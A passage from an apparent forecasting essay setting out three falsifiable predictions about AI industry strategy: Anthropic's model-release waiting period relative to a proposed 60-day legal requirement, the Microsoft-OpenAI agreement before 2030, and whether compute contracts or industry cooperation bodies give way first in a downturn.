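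3. Anthropic's own waiting period will stay below the 60 days it wants the law to require, at least until the end of 2027, unless its main rivals accept something similar. The prediction fails if Anthropic waits 60 days or more with every significantly better model while OpenAI and Google do not. There may be an early sign soon, since Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

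4. Microsoft and OpenAI will loosen their agreement again before 2030, because both are still gaining alternatives. If the terms of April 2026 are still in force, unchanged, when OpenAI's revenue payments end in 2030, this is wrong.

5. In a downturn, the large computing contracts will give way before the cheap forms of cooperation do. Suppose that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta falls year on year for two quarters in a row. Within the following year, at least one leading developer will cut or postpone a major computing commitment, while the Frontier Model Forum and the Agentic AI Foundation carry on. The prediction fails if either body closes first, or if the contracts all survive intact.
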